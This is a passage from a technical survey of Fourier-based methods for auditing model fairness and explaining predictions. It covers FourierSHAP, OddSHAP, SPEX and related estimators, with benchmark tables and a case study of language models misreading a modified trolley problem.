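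In the later *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) focus on such changes and no longer use Fourier coefficients. The auditor receives random cases labelled by the current model and a class of models that the owner may adopt later. From these, the auditor estimates the current model's parity and finds models in the new class that match it. They tested this on logistic regressions that the owner might replace with a multilayer perceptron or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in parity was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on Student, although they also report errors consistently below 0.005. The matching models have the same approval gap as the old one, but they may approve different people.

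### Stand-ins for the attribute

A model can also produce unequal outcomes without using the protected attribute. Suppose a lender approves exactly the applicants from certain postcodes, and 90 per cent of one group live there but only 10 per cent of the other. The approval rates are 90 and 10 per cent, a gap of 80 percentage points. But if the auditor draws group and postcode independently, the gap disappears and f̂({A}) is 0. The attribute's influence is 0 under either distribution, because changing someone's group without changing their postcode never affects the decision.

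Measuring statistical parity on real applicants detects unequal outcomes, but it can't show whether they come from the attribute or from a stand-in for it. With independent, uniform inputs, a non-zero f̂({A}) proves that the model uses the attribute itself, but this test doesn't detect the use of stand-ins. To check for both direct use and stand-ins, an auditor needs to test the model on both distributions.

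Data on real applicants is harder to obtain than random inputs. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that when an auditor knows the population only approximately, the resulting bias in a fairness estimate is bounded by a linear function of the statistical distance between the assumed and true distributions. The postcode example fits this pattern, since the two distributions of group and postcode are 0.4 apart and the audit misses a gap of 0.8, twice that distance.

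Choosing inputs is even harder for text, because no single bit records whom a document is about. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) audits black-box language models using a pool of documents whose groups and correct labels are known. It measures the difference between groups in how often the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Auditors can calculate this difference without flipping an attribute, but unlike statistical parity, it requires correct labels.

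Model owners may also restrict the queries. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a scheme in which the auditor chooses queries from a pool of samples that the owner has prepared to reveal little about the model. The Goldreich–Levin search would work under this scheme only if the owner included pairs of samples that agree on all the later inputs, and a pool of ordinary cases would rarely contain such pairs.

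## Tree ensembles and small networks with sparse spectra: FourierSHAP and OddSHAP

An auditor who can only query a model needs something like the Goldreich–Levin search to find its large Fourier coefficients, but one who has full access to a decision tree can write down its whole spectrum directly. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) builds on this with FourierSHAP, which computes a model's spectrum once and then converts it into SHAP values for any number of predictions. (The 2024 version was titled *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation*.) Nobody can read off a neural network's spectrum this way, so FourierSHAP estimates it from queries.

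### The spectrum of a decision tree

Suppose a tree first asks about input xᵢ and continues with subtree t₊ after a yes and t₋ after a no. Since (1 + xᵢ)/2 is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and (1 − xᵢ)/2 is the reverse,

t(x) = (1 + xᵢ)/2 · t₊(x) + (1 − xᵢ)/2 · t₋(x) = ½(t₊ + t₋) + ½xᵢ(t₊ − t₋).

Neither subtree has any reason to ask about xᵢ again, so for every set S without i,

t̂(S) = ½(t̂₊(S) + t̂₋(S)), and t̂(S ∪ {i}) = ½(t̂₊(S) − t̂₋(S)).

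A leaf is a constant, so its only Fourier coefficient is on the empty set. Working up from the leaves, we combine the two lists of coefficients below each question into one. Kushilevitz and Mansour used this structure in 1993.

The lender who judges one group by income and the other by savings uses a decision tree of depth 2. The root tests group membership x₁, and the subtrees are x₂ and x₃. The recursion gives ½(x₂ + x₃) + ½x₁(x₂ − x₃), the same expansion that the search needed 22 weights to find.

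Each level of questions adds at most one input to any set, so a tree of depth d has degree at most d. Each level also combines the lists of two subtrees and at most doubles their total length, so the number of coefficients grows at most fourfold per level, which gives the usual bound of 4ᵈ. Both lists contain the empty set, which needs counting only once. This lowers the maximum to (4ᵈ + 2)/3, or 6 coefficients at depth 2, 22 at depth 3 and 21,846 at depth 8. The lender's tree has only four of the possible six because both of its subtrees approve half of all applicants, which makes the coefficients on ∅ and {x₁} zero.

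Lopsided trees have far fewer nonzero Fourier coefficients than the bound allows. For example, the alarm that sounds only when ten lights are on is a tree of depth 10 that stops at the first light that is off. It has 1,024 nonzero coefficients, while the bound allows about 350,000.

### From a sum of trees to a vote

Random forests average the outputs of many trees, and boosted ensembles such as XGBoost and CatBoost add them. Each Fourier coefficient of the ensemble is therefore the average or sum of the trees' coefficients, so an ensemble of T trees still has degree at most d and at most T · 4ᵈ nonzero coefficients. The influence of xᵢ on the ensemble's score is the sum of the squares of the ensemble's coefficients on sets that contain i.

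This bound holds for the score but not for the yes-or-no output computed from it. For example, if three trees each test one input and output x₁, x₂ and x₃, their sum has three non-zero coefficients and degree 1. Their majority vote also has a non-zero coefficient on the set of all three inputs, so its degree is 3. With 101 such trees, the sum has 101 non-zero coefficients, while the majority vote has one for every odd-sized set of inputs, or 2¹⁰⁰ in total.

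Running T trees of depth d one after another and taking their vote amounts to a single tree of depth T · d, so the vote has degree at most T · d and at most 4^(Td) nonzero coefficients. For 20 trees of depth 3, the bound on the number of coefficients is 1,280 for the sum of the trees and about 10³⁶ for their vote. The bound for the vote no longer guarantees a short exact list of coefficients, though much of the weight may still lie on small sets, as it does for the majority of 101 inputs.

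An analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the score, as FourierSHAP does. But an input can change the score without affecting the decision, as the input with the smallest weight does in the four-input threshold unit when the threshold is 9.

### From coefficients to SHAP values

To evaluate the model when only some features are known, FourierSHAP takes those features from the explained input x* and the rest from a row z of a background dataset D, then averages the model's output over all rows. This is the "interventional" version of SHAP, which ignores any dependence between known and missing features. It always gives a SHAP value of zero to a feature the model never uses, whereas sampling the missing features conditionally on the known ones does not guarantee this.

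SHAP values add up when functions do, so it is enough to find them for one parity function χ_T and one row z. Let m be the number of inputs in T on which x* and z differ. Start from z and switch the features to their values in x* one at a time, in random order. The parity changes sign each time one of these m inputs switches, and never otherwise, so its jumps alternate between +2 and −2. Each of the m inputs is equally likely to come first, second and so on up to last. Its SHAP value is therefore the average of the m jumps. If m is even, the jumps cancel. If m is odd, one jump is left over, and the m inputs share it equally:

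SHAP value of i for χ_T = 2χ_T(x*)/m if m is odd and i is one of the m inputs, and 0 otherwise.

Gorji and colleagues prove the same formula by counting subsets. The formula avoids the definition's sum over 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets, so we only need to count m.

As an example, take the parity x₁x₂x₃, explain the input (+, +, +), and use four background rows:

| Background row | Inputs that differ | m | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ | Value for x₃ |
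|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−, −, −) | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| (−, −, +) | x₁, x₂ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−, +, +) | x₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (+, +, +) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | ⅔ | ⅙ | ⅙ |

The three averages add up to 1, as they should, because the parity is 1 at the explained input and averages 0 over the background. Although x₁x₂x₃ is symmetric in its inputs, x₁ gets four times as much as each of the others, only because its value differs from the one in the explained input in more background rows.

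An input's SHAP value for a whole model h is the sum of its SHAP values for the individual parities, each multiplied by the parity's coefficient ĥ(T). With k coefficients, computing all n SHAP values of a prediction takes on the order of n · |D| · k operations. For majority of three with the single background row (−, −, −), each input gets 2 · ½ = 1 from its own term and −½ · ⅔ = −⅓ from the triple, for a total of ⅔. This equals ⅓ on the 0/1 scale, which matches the Shapley value from the first section.

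The formula becomes simpler still if the background contains every combination of inputs equally often. A parity then averages zero until all its inputs are known, so whichever input comes last gets the whole value, and each comes last in the same share of orders:

SHAP value of i = the sum of f̂(T) χ_T(x*) / |T| over all sets T that contain i.

When XOR predicts +1, each input now gets ½, whereas each got a Shapley value of zero when the comparison was a single baseline that differed in both inputs. For the lender with two rules, group membership gets ¼(x₁x₂ − x₁x₃). For a member of the first group, this is +½ with high income and low savings, and −½ with low income and high savings. It is 0 for members of either group when income and savings are both high or both low. These values average to zero over all applicants, although group membership has influence ½. Averaging signed SHAP values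 could therefore miss the lender's dependence on group membership, while averaging their absolute values would reveal it.

*SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) extends the link between spectrum and SHAP values to features that can take more than two values. If the features are independent, each SHAP value is still a weighted sum of the model's generalised Fourier coefficients.

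### Estimating a network's spectrum from queries

A trained network has no leaves from which to start the recursion. Gorji and colleagues rely instead on evidence that fully connected networks tend to learn functions with most of their weight on small sets, a tendency that a later section examines. If a model has only k non-zero coefficients, a sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform can find them without computing the other 2ⁿ − k. The algorithm they use, which Amrollahi and colleagues published in 2019, needs a number of queries proportional to n · k, or to k · d · log n if the degree is at most d. With 236 inputs, 1,000 coefficients and degree 3, these products are 236,000 and about 16,000, before the constant factors. (How such transforms work inside comes with the language models in the next section.)

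No real network has exactly k non-zero coefficients, but the algorithm still guarantees a squared error within a constant factor of the best that any k coefficients could achieve. If the weight is spread over many more than k sets, even the best k coefficients approximate the network poorly, and so does the recovered polynomial. Low degree only partly prevents this, because 236 inputs have about 2.2 million sets of size three or less. The user can check the result by comparing the polynomial with the network on fresh inputs. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the outputs. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

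Errors in the spectrum have a limited effect on the SHAP values. An input's SHAP value for a single parity is at most 2 in absolute value, so leaving out a coefficient changes each SHAP value by at most twice that coefficient's absolute value. The errors from leaving out thousands of tiny coefficients can still add up.

### Tests on proteins and GPU code

Gorji and colleagues tested FourierSHAP on four datasets with yes/no features, some of which encode categories:

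| Dataset | Features | Quantity to predict | Model queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | 13 | Brightness of a fluorescent protein | Neural network |
| SGEMM | 40 | Running time of a matrix product on a GPU | Neural network |
| GB1 | 80 | Stability and function of a protein | Random forest |
| avGFP | 236 | Brightness of another fluorescent protein | CatBoost |

Both networks have three hidden layers of 300 units. All the tasks are regressions, so the results apply only to a classifier's score, not directly to its yes/no answer. The answer may not have a sparse spectrum even when the score does, for the same reason as with the voting trees.

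The first test compared the recovered polynomials with the models on uniformly random inputs. For the tree ensembles, R² reached 1 as k grew, as expected for functions with few nonzero coefficients, and deeper trees needed more coefficients. The networks' spectra are not exactly sparse, but a sparse approximation fitted them well too. The test is demanding because random inputs lie far from the training data, but it can miss errors that matter for SHAP. SHAP queries the model only on mixtures of an explained input and a background row, and a polynomial can fit well on average over all 2ⁿ inputs but poorly in that small region.

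The second test compared FourierSHAP's speed with that of KernelSHAP, the standard black-box estimator, which samples subsets of features and solves a regression for each prediction. On the SGEMM network, with 100 predictions to explain and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP took 35 seconds and FourierSHAP took 14 milliseconds. With 400 of each, they took 265 seconds and 213 milliseconds. FourierSHAP's times evidently exclude the search for the spectrum, which is usually the slowest step, so the method is much more attractive for explaining thousands of predictions from one model than for explaining a single prediction.

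KernelSHAP also ran at its default settings, which use more samples than a rough answer requires. On GB1, a tenth of the default number of samples gave SHAP values with an R² of 0.991 against converged ones, in 28 per cent of the time. Using fewer samples would narrow the speed gap slightly, but not by orders of magnitude.

LinRegSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP with less sampling noise, needed fewer queries but was still 10 to 10,000 times slower than FourierSHAP. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input through the layers of a network, was 10 to 100 times slower and less accurate, even though it has access to the network's internals. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to output SHAP values directly, was the closest competitor, but at similar speeds FourierSHAP was more accurate on three of the four datasets. FastSHAP also needs retraining for every new background dataset,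 whereas FourierSHAP keeps the same spectrum and only changes the rows in the formula. Training FastSHAP for four background datasets took between 22 minutes and 10 hours.

For tree ensembles with known structure, Gorji and colleagues compared FourierSHAP with TreeSHAP and three faster versions of it. They trained random forests of 20 trees on all four datasets, with maximum depths from 3 to 8, and computed each forest's spectrum by the recursion. They then discarded some small coefficients, keeping at least 99.95 per cent of the squared weight. The resulting SHAP values matched TreeSHAP's with an R² of at least 0.99, although the researchers describe them as identical.

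FourierSHAP was at least about ten times faster at every depth on Entacmaea and SGEMM. It was also clearly faster on GB1 and avGFP, but its advantage shrank as the trees got deeper, probably because deeper trees can have many more coefficients. By the bounds above, twenty trees have at most 440 coefficients at depth 3 and 436,920 at depth 8. Each added level multiplies the bound by about four but only doubles the number of leaves. On Entacmaea, the number of coefficients can't exceed 8,192 at any depth, because its 13 inputs have only that many subsets.

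Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, take a similar approach to models of biological sequences, doing most of the computation once. This is particularly useful to biologists, who may need to explain a model's predictions for thousands of sequences to reach a general conclusion.

### Sets of even size and Shapley values

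FourierSHAP works with the model's own inputs, which have to be yes or no, so a user must first sort continuous features such as age into categories. An alternative is to take one prediction and treat each feature as kept (+1) or missing (−1), as in the loan example of the first section. This gives a function v for any model, including models of text and images, but v describes only that prediction, so the user must find its spectrum again for the next one.

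In this function, the comparison is always between all features kept and all features missing. Every input of a parity differs between the two, so m is simply the size of the set, and the formula above becomes

Shapley value of i = 2 · the sum of v̂(T)/|T| over all sets T of odd size that contain i.

Sets of even size contribute nothing to the Shapley value. This doesn't contradict the XOR example with a uniform background, because the model's inputs are the answers, while the inputs to v are whether each answer is kept or missing. If a background row has the same second answer as the applicant, replacing that answer changes nothing. The XOR then depends only on whether the first answer is kept, so the only set that can contribute has size one, which is odd. The Banzhaf value uses only one coefficient and equals 2v̂({i}).

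Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use the cancellation to improve estimates from limited samples. They split v into an odd part, which changes sign when all kept features become missing and vice versa, and an even part, which stays the same. For a subset S and its complement Sᶜ, the odd part is

½(v(S) − v(Sᶜ)).

A parity on an even number of inputs has the same value on S and Sᶜ, so the subtraction removes it. Users of KernelSHAP had long known that sampling subsets in such pairs gives better estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that with paired samples the regression splits into two separate problems, one for the even part and one for the odd part, and only the odd one affects the Shapley values. Adding all pairs of features to a regression on single features therefore doesn't change the estimated Shapley values, and neither does adding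 all sets of four to a regression that already includes the triples.

### OddSHAP

The odd part alone still has too many terms to fit. With 101 features there are 166,650 sets of three, and far more of five. OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, therefore picks a few of them with the help of trees:

1. Sample subsets in complementary pairs and run the model on each, m runs in all.
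2. Fit boosted trees to the results as a surrogate for v, by default 100 trees of depth at most 10.
3. Compute the surrogate's spectrum and keep the odd-sized sets with the largest coefficients. Together with the n single features, about m/10 sets go into the next step, which leaves ten samples per unknown.
4. Discard the surrogate's coefficients and fit new ones for the chosen sets to the model's actual outputs, forcing the polynomial to match v exactly when all features are kept and when all are missing.
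5. Convert the new coefficients into Shapley values with the formula for odd sets.

Step 4 fits a regression instead of using the surrogate's coefficients because a boosted ensemble may never match a neural network exactly, however many samples it gets. If the regression covers all subsets and uses KernelSHAP's weights, its polynomial has the same Shapley values as the model, as long as it includes all the individual features. This holds whichever larger sets it includes, so a poor choice in step 3 makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it in the long run. If m is below 10n, there are too few samples for the regression, and OddSHAP returns the surrogate's own Shapley values.

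Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on eight benchmarks, with 30 predictions each. DistilBERT is a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, here 14-token excerpts, and ViT is an image classifier whose input they divided into 16 patches. The other benchmarks use XGBoost on tabular data, including two synthetic datasets (IL60 and CG60). The table gives each estimator's mean squared error, in millionths, for about 100 model runs per feature. LeverageSHAP is in effect OddSHAP without the larger sets, and RegressionMSR fits boosted trees and then corrects their errors by sampling. The models' outputs have different scales, so only errors in the same row are comparable.

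| Benchmark | Features | FourierSHAP | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 19,000 | 77 | 31 | 46 |
| Estate | 15 | 30,000 | 340 | 13 | 0.51 |
| ViT | 16 | 4,900 | 35 | 10 | 13 |
| Cancer | 30 | 77,000 | 32 | 300 | 4.2 |
| IL60 | 60 | 4,100 | 26 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| CG60 | 60 | 8,500 | 25 | 76 | 6.2 |
| NHANES | 79 | 170,000 | 620 | 240 | 58 |
| Crime | 101 | 190,000,000 | 750,000 | 560,000 | 130,000 |

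OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven methods in the full comparison, and FourierSHAP had the worst. The benchmark's setup helps explain the contrast with FourierSHAP's own results. Each prediction had a new function v and its own small budget, so FourierSHAP could not compute one good spectrum and reuse it for many predictions, as it was designed to do. Still, the benchmark shows that its sparse transform is a bad choice when the budget is a few thousand runs for a single prediction.

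RegressionMSR did slightly better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks, DistilBERT and ViT. FFD-RD, which assumes that interactions of five or more features don't exist, had an error of 0.64 on Cancer against OddSHAP's 4.2, and Fumagalli and colleagues report that it had the lowest error on most of the tree benchmarks at comparable budgets. Its error was far worse than OddSHAP's on the networks, at 1,600 on DistilBERT and 530 on ViT. To explain the difference, they estimated each function's spectrum from 100,000 samples. The tree ensembles had almost no weight on sets of more than five features, but the two networks had a substantial amount there. The evidence for treating trained networks as low-degree functions comes mainly from small, fully connected networks, and DistilBERT and ViT are neither small nor fully connected.

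The larger sets help. With 10,000 model runs and about 1,000 coefficients, OddSHAP's error was at least 6 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's on every benchmark, and 62 times smaller on Cancer. When there were too many sets for the number of samples, the regression began to fit noise and the error rose again. Limiting the surrogate's trees to a depth below 5 also made the estimates worse, presumably because a tree of depth 2 can't represent an interaction of three features. The regression's running time grows with the cube of m, which makes it slow for large budgets, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of sets.

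## Explaining a language model's classification by masking words: SPEX and ProxySPEX

Each position in a language model's input can hold any of many thousands of words or word fragments, not just a yes or no, so nobody can list the model's answers in a table like the lender's. The solution, as in OddSHAP, is to fix one text and give each of its words a yes/no input, which is +1 if the word stays and −1 if a marker for an unknown word replaces it. The model's scores on the 2ⁿ masked versions of an n-word text define a function v. The spectrum of v describes the prediction for that text, not the whole classifier, so a word such as "never" may have a large coefficient in one film review and none in the next.

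The inputs can also be larger units, such as the sentences of a long document. When the model generates an answer instead of choosing a class, the usual score is the log-probability it assigns to its original answer given the masked text.

### Two words that work together

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why explanations need to include combinations of words. A sentiment classifier rates the sentence as positive, and masking "never" turns the rating negative. Methods that give each word a single number score both "never" and "fails" as positive, so a reader can't tell that the two words form a double negative.

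Some invented scores show how this happens. Suppose only these two words matter. The last two columns are predictions from two explanations that score each word separately:

| Words kept | Score | Sum of Shapley values | Best single-word fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| never | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| fails | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

With a for "never" and b for "fails", the Fourier expansion is

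v = ½ + (3/2)a + ½b + (3/2)ab.

The Shapley values are 3 for "never" and 1 for "fails". Adding "fails" raises the score by 4 when "never" is present and lowers it by 2 when it isn't, which averages to +1. "Her acting ___ fails to impress" therefore scores −2, not the +1 that a reader might predict from the Shapley value of "fails". The coefficient on the pair, which is as large as the one on "never", captures how the effect of each word depends on the other.

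### What a chosen list of parities leaves out

How wrong must an explanation be if it may only use certain parity functions? Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, give an exact answer. Let C be the list of allowed sets and g an explanation built from them. Parseval's identity, applied to v − g, gives

average of (v − g)² = Σ_{S in C} (v̂(S) − ĝ(S))² + Σ_{S not in C} v̂(S)².

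Zhang and colleagues call the first sum the truthful gap. It compares only the coefficients in C, so copying them from v to g makes it zero. The second sum adds up v's squared coefficients outside C. No choice of g changes this sum, so it is the smallest error an explanation built from C can have.

In the example, C contains the constant and the two single words, and the weight outside it is (3/2)² = 9/4. The best single-word fit is off by 1.5 in every row, so its average squared error equals this minimum. The Shapley values give the correct output for the complete sentence and for the one with both words masked, but are off by 3 in the two rows with one word masked, so their average squared error is 4½. Half of that is the truthful gap, which arises because their sum has a constant term of 2, while v has a constant term of ½.

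Zhang and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't be simple, use the same function for every masked version, and match the model exactly on whichever version it explains. They call this an impossible trinity. It holds because a single function that matches the model on every version is the model itself, which isn't simple. Shapley values don't use the same function for every version, while an explanation with fixed Fourier coefficients does but doesn't match the model exactly.

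Their own method, Harmonica, is a regression on all parities up to a chosen size, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. They tested it on film reviews, with sentences as inputs, and measured the truthful gap for sets of up to three sentences. Harmonica's gap was 0.17, against 1.39 for SHAP, 5.34 for LIME (which fits a sparse linear model near the original text) and 15.5 for Faith-Shap (which extends Shapley values to groups). Harmonica's smaller gap is expected, because it minimises almost exactly this quantity. The method is limited by the number of parities, since a thousand words have 166 million sets of three, too many to include in a regression.

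### Folding the spectrum

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, looks for the few sets worth including without checking all the others. It is a sparse Fourier transform, like the one in FourierSHAP, and it assumes that a few coefficients, all belonging to small sets, carry nearly all the weight. It chooses all its masks in advance, so the model can process them in parallel.

SPEX starts by putting the words into b random groups, where each word joins each group with probability ½. Each group has a switch that toggles its words between kept and masked, so a second switch can restore a word that the first one masked. The model's scores on the 2ᵇ switch settings form a function with only 2ᵇ Fourier coefficients.

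The switches are y₁, …, y_b, each +1 or −1. Each xᵢ is the product of the switches for its groups, so every parity of words becomes a parity of switches. Many sets of words become the same parity of switches, and their coefficients add up, which Kang and colleagues call aliasing. This reduces the long list of coefficients to 2ᵇ sums, one for each parity of switches.

Here is the smallest example that shows the whole idea. A text has four words, and its function is v = 3x₄ + 2x₁x₂, which the analyst doesn't know. With two switches, let

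x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂, x₃ = y₁y₂, x₄ = y₁.

The model's scores on the four settings (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) are 5, 1, −5 and −1. Multiplying these scores by each parity of the switches and averaging gives 3 for y₁, 2 for y₁y₂, and 0 for the other two bins. The y₁ bin combines the coefficients of four sets, {1}, {4}, {2,3} and {1,2,3,4}, so the analyst does not yet know which of them account for the 3.

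To find out which, SPEX repeats the runs with certain words flipped in every mask. Flipping x₁ reverses the sign of every coefficient on a set that contains x₁ and leaves the others alone:

| Bin | Sets folded into it | Original masks | x₁ flipped | x₂ flipped | Set present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | ∅, {1,4}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| y₁ | {1}, {4}, {2,3}, {1,2,3,4} | 3 | 3 | 3 | {4} |
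| y₂ | {2}, {1,3}, {3,4}, {1,2,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| y₁y₂ | {3}, {1,2}, {2,4}, {1,3,4} | 2 | −2 | −2 | {1,2} |

In the second row, neither flip changes the sign, so the set must be {4}, the only one of the four that contains neither x₁ nor x₂. In the last row, both flips change the sign, so the set must be {1,2}, the only one that contains both x₁ and x₂. The analyst has recovered the whole function from 12 runs instead of 16, and the reduction is much larger for longer texts.

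Two large coefficients can land in the same bin. If the example also had a term x₁, the y₁ bin would hold 4, then 2 with x₁ flipped, then 4 with x₂ flipped. Flipping an input can change only the sign of a single coefficient, so the change in size shows that the bin contains more than one. To separate them, SPEX folds the spectrum three times with different random groups. If a second folding uses x₃ = y₁ and x₄ = y₁y₂ instead, the term x₁ is alone in its bin, with coefficient 1. Subtracting its contribution from the first folding leaves 3, 3 and 3 in the y₁ bin, which identifies {4} as before.

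### Finding the set with an error-correcting code

SPEX flips a whole selection of words in each round, because flipping one word at a time would take a thousand extra rounds for a thousand words. If a bin has one large coefficient, the bin's sign changes when the selection contains an odd number of the words in that coefficient's set. Each round therefore shows whether that number is odd or even, and SPEX has to choose selections whose combined results identify any small set.

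Engineers solved this problem long ago for noisy channels. A sender adds check bits to a message, each the XOR of some of the message bits. With a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, the receiver can then locate up to t wrong bits anywhere in an n-bit transmission using only about t · log₂ n check bits.

SPEX treats a set of words as a message, with a 1 for each word in the set and a 0 for every other word. The signs of the bin supply the check bits. The message is unknown, so SPEX fills it with zeros and the decoder corrects the errors. Each word in the set counts as one error, as does each sign reversed by noise. If there are at most t errors in total, the decoder returns exactly the right set.

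Kang and colleagues use t = 5, so the basic decoder tolerates three wrong signs when finding a pair of words and none when finding a set of five. It can't find a set of six. A refined version also tries alternatives for the least certain signs, and can sometimes correct more than five mistakes.

The complete search is a form of message passing between bins and coefficients:

1. Run the model on all the masks and compute the bins of the three foldings.
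2. Try to decode each bin. Accept a set only if it belongs in that bin and its expected pattern of signs matches the observed values closely.
3. Estimate the set's coefficient by averaging the bin over all rounds, after correcting the signs. If several bins yield the same set, average their estimates.
4. Subtract the coefficient from the set's bin in every folding, and try the affected bins again. Stop when no bin yields anything new.

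With b = 8, each folding has 256 bins. For the longest film reviews in the tests below, SPEX found 82 coefficients on average. If 82 coefficients fall into 256 bins at random, each has a 73 per cent chance of being alone in its bin in a given folding and a 98 per cent chance of being alone in at least one of three foldings. The small coefficients also fall into these bins. If their total squared weight is W, each bin receives about W/256 of it as noise, so a coefficient has to be clearly larger than √W/16 before its signs are reliable.

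The number of model runs is about

C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n,

where C is the number of foldings. For C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 1,000 this comes to 3 · 256 · 5 · 9.97, or about 38,000. The experiments actually used 43,008 at this length. BCH codes only come in certain sizes, and the first one with room for 1,000 words needs 55 check bits. With the unflipped round that makes 56 rounds of 768 masks. By comparison, a thousand words have more than eight trillion sets of five.

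Noise and large sets can each make the decoder fail, and Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis to future work. The Goldreich–Levin search has a guarantee for any function, but it needed hundreds of millions of queries for 100 inputs. SPEX needs fewer queries because it assumes the spectrum is sparse. If that assumption is wrong, the only sign is a poor fit on fresh masks.

### Faithfulness on reviews and questions

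Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. In the first, DistilBERT rated the sentiment of 160 film reviews of up to about 2,000 words. In the other two, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which require adding, counting or sorting facts in a paragraph. Each input was a sentence in HotpotQA and a word in the other two datasets.

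They measured faithfulness as R² on 10,000 random masks per text. The table also includes Faith-Banzhaf, which fits all sets up to a given size. Its smallest possible error is the weight on larger sets, by the formula above. The number in brackets is the largest size that was feasible.

| Dataset | Inputs | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 (4) |
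| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 (2) |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 (2) |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 (4) |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 (3) |
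| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

SPEX beats the single-input methods in every row. It does not always beat Faith-Banzhaf, but that method must list every set and soon becomes too slow. SPEX's result in the first row is unimpressive, because its budget for such short reviews is at least 16,128 masks, and a 13-word review has only 8,192 masked versions.

SHAP's R² values are negative, but R² measures how well an explanation predicts the scores of masked texts, which SHAP wasn't designed to do. Shapley values must add up to the score of the complete text. In the two-word example, this constraint reduced R² from 0.53, the best a single-word explanation can do, to 0.05. With hundreds of words, it can push the predictions for half-masked texts far from the actual scores.

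Apart from sampling error, the Banzhaf column shows the share of the variance that comes from single inputs, about 60 per cent for the longest reviews. SPEX explains another 12 per cent with 82 coefficients, fewer than a tenth of the number of words. The remaining 29 per cent comes from sets of inputs that SPEX didn't find, or from errors in the coefficients it did find.

High faithfulness on random masks doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the original text. In a text of 1,000 words, nearly all random masks keep between 440 and 560 of them. Faithfulness therefore measures the surrogate's accuracy only on texts missing about half their words, which are very different from the complete text whose classification the reader wants to understand.

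In a removal test, each method selects the r inputs whose removal should change the score the most, and the experimenter masks only those inputs, leaving the rest of the text intact. Kang and colleagues report that, on long texts from all three datasets, masking the inputs selected by SPEX changed the score more than masking those selected by the single-input methods. On texts with 32 to 63 inputs, SPEX did about as well as methods that fit all pairs of inputs on film reviews, and better than them on the two question-answering datasets.

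HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences a person needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten most important interactions and measured what share of the sentences in them were labelled. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap with sets of up to three, at every number of masks they tried. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important set of three consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. This is good evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences but weaker evidence about interactions, because a set gets the maximum score whenever all its sentences are labelled, whether or not the model combines them.

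### A trolley that runs the other way

In one case study, Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a commercial model whose weights are not public, on a modified trolley problem. The runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever would only risk a strained muscle. The model had to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time.

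The score was the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". SHAP attributed the model's wrong answer more to the two occurrences of "trolley" than to any other word. SPEX found a large negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This suggests that the model recognised the famous puzzle and gave the answer to that instead.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this explanation. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference to the answer, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This strongly supports the four-word explanation over the single-word one, at least for this prompt. The evidence would be stronger with a control that changed only "pulling" and "lever", because those two words might be enough without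 "trolley".

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters also failed, answering correctly in 11.8 per cent of 1,000 attempts, but apparently for a different reason. SPEX gave negative coefficients to many words in the final sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Deleting this sentence raised accuracy, though only to 20.8 per cent, even though the sentence argues for the right answer. The negative coefficients therefore reflected a real effect.

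### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

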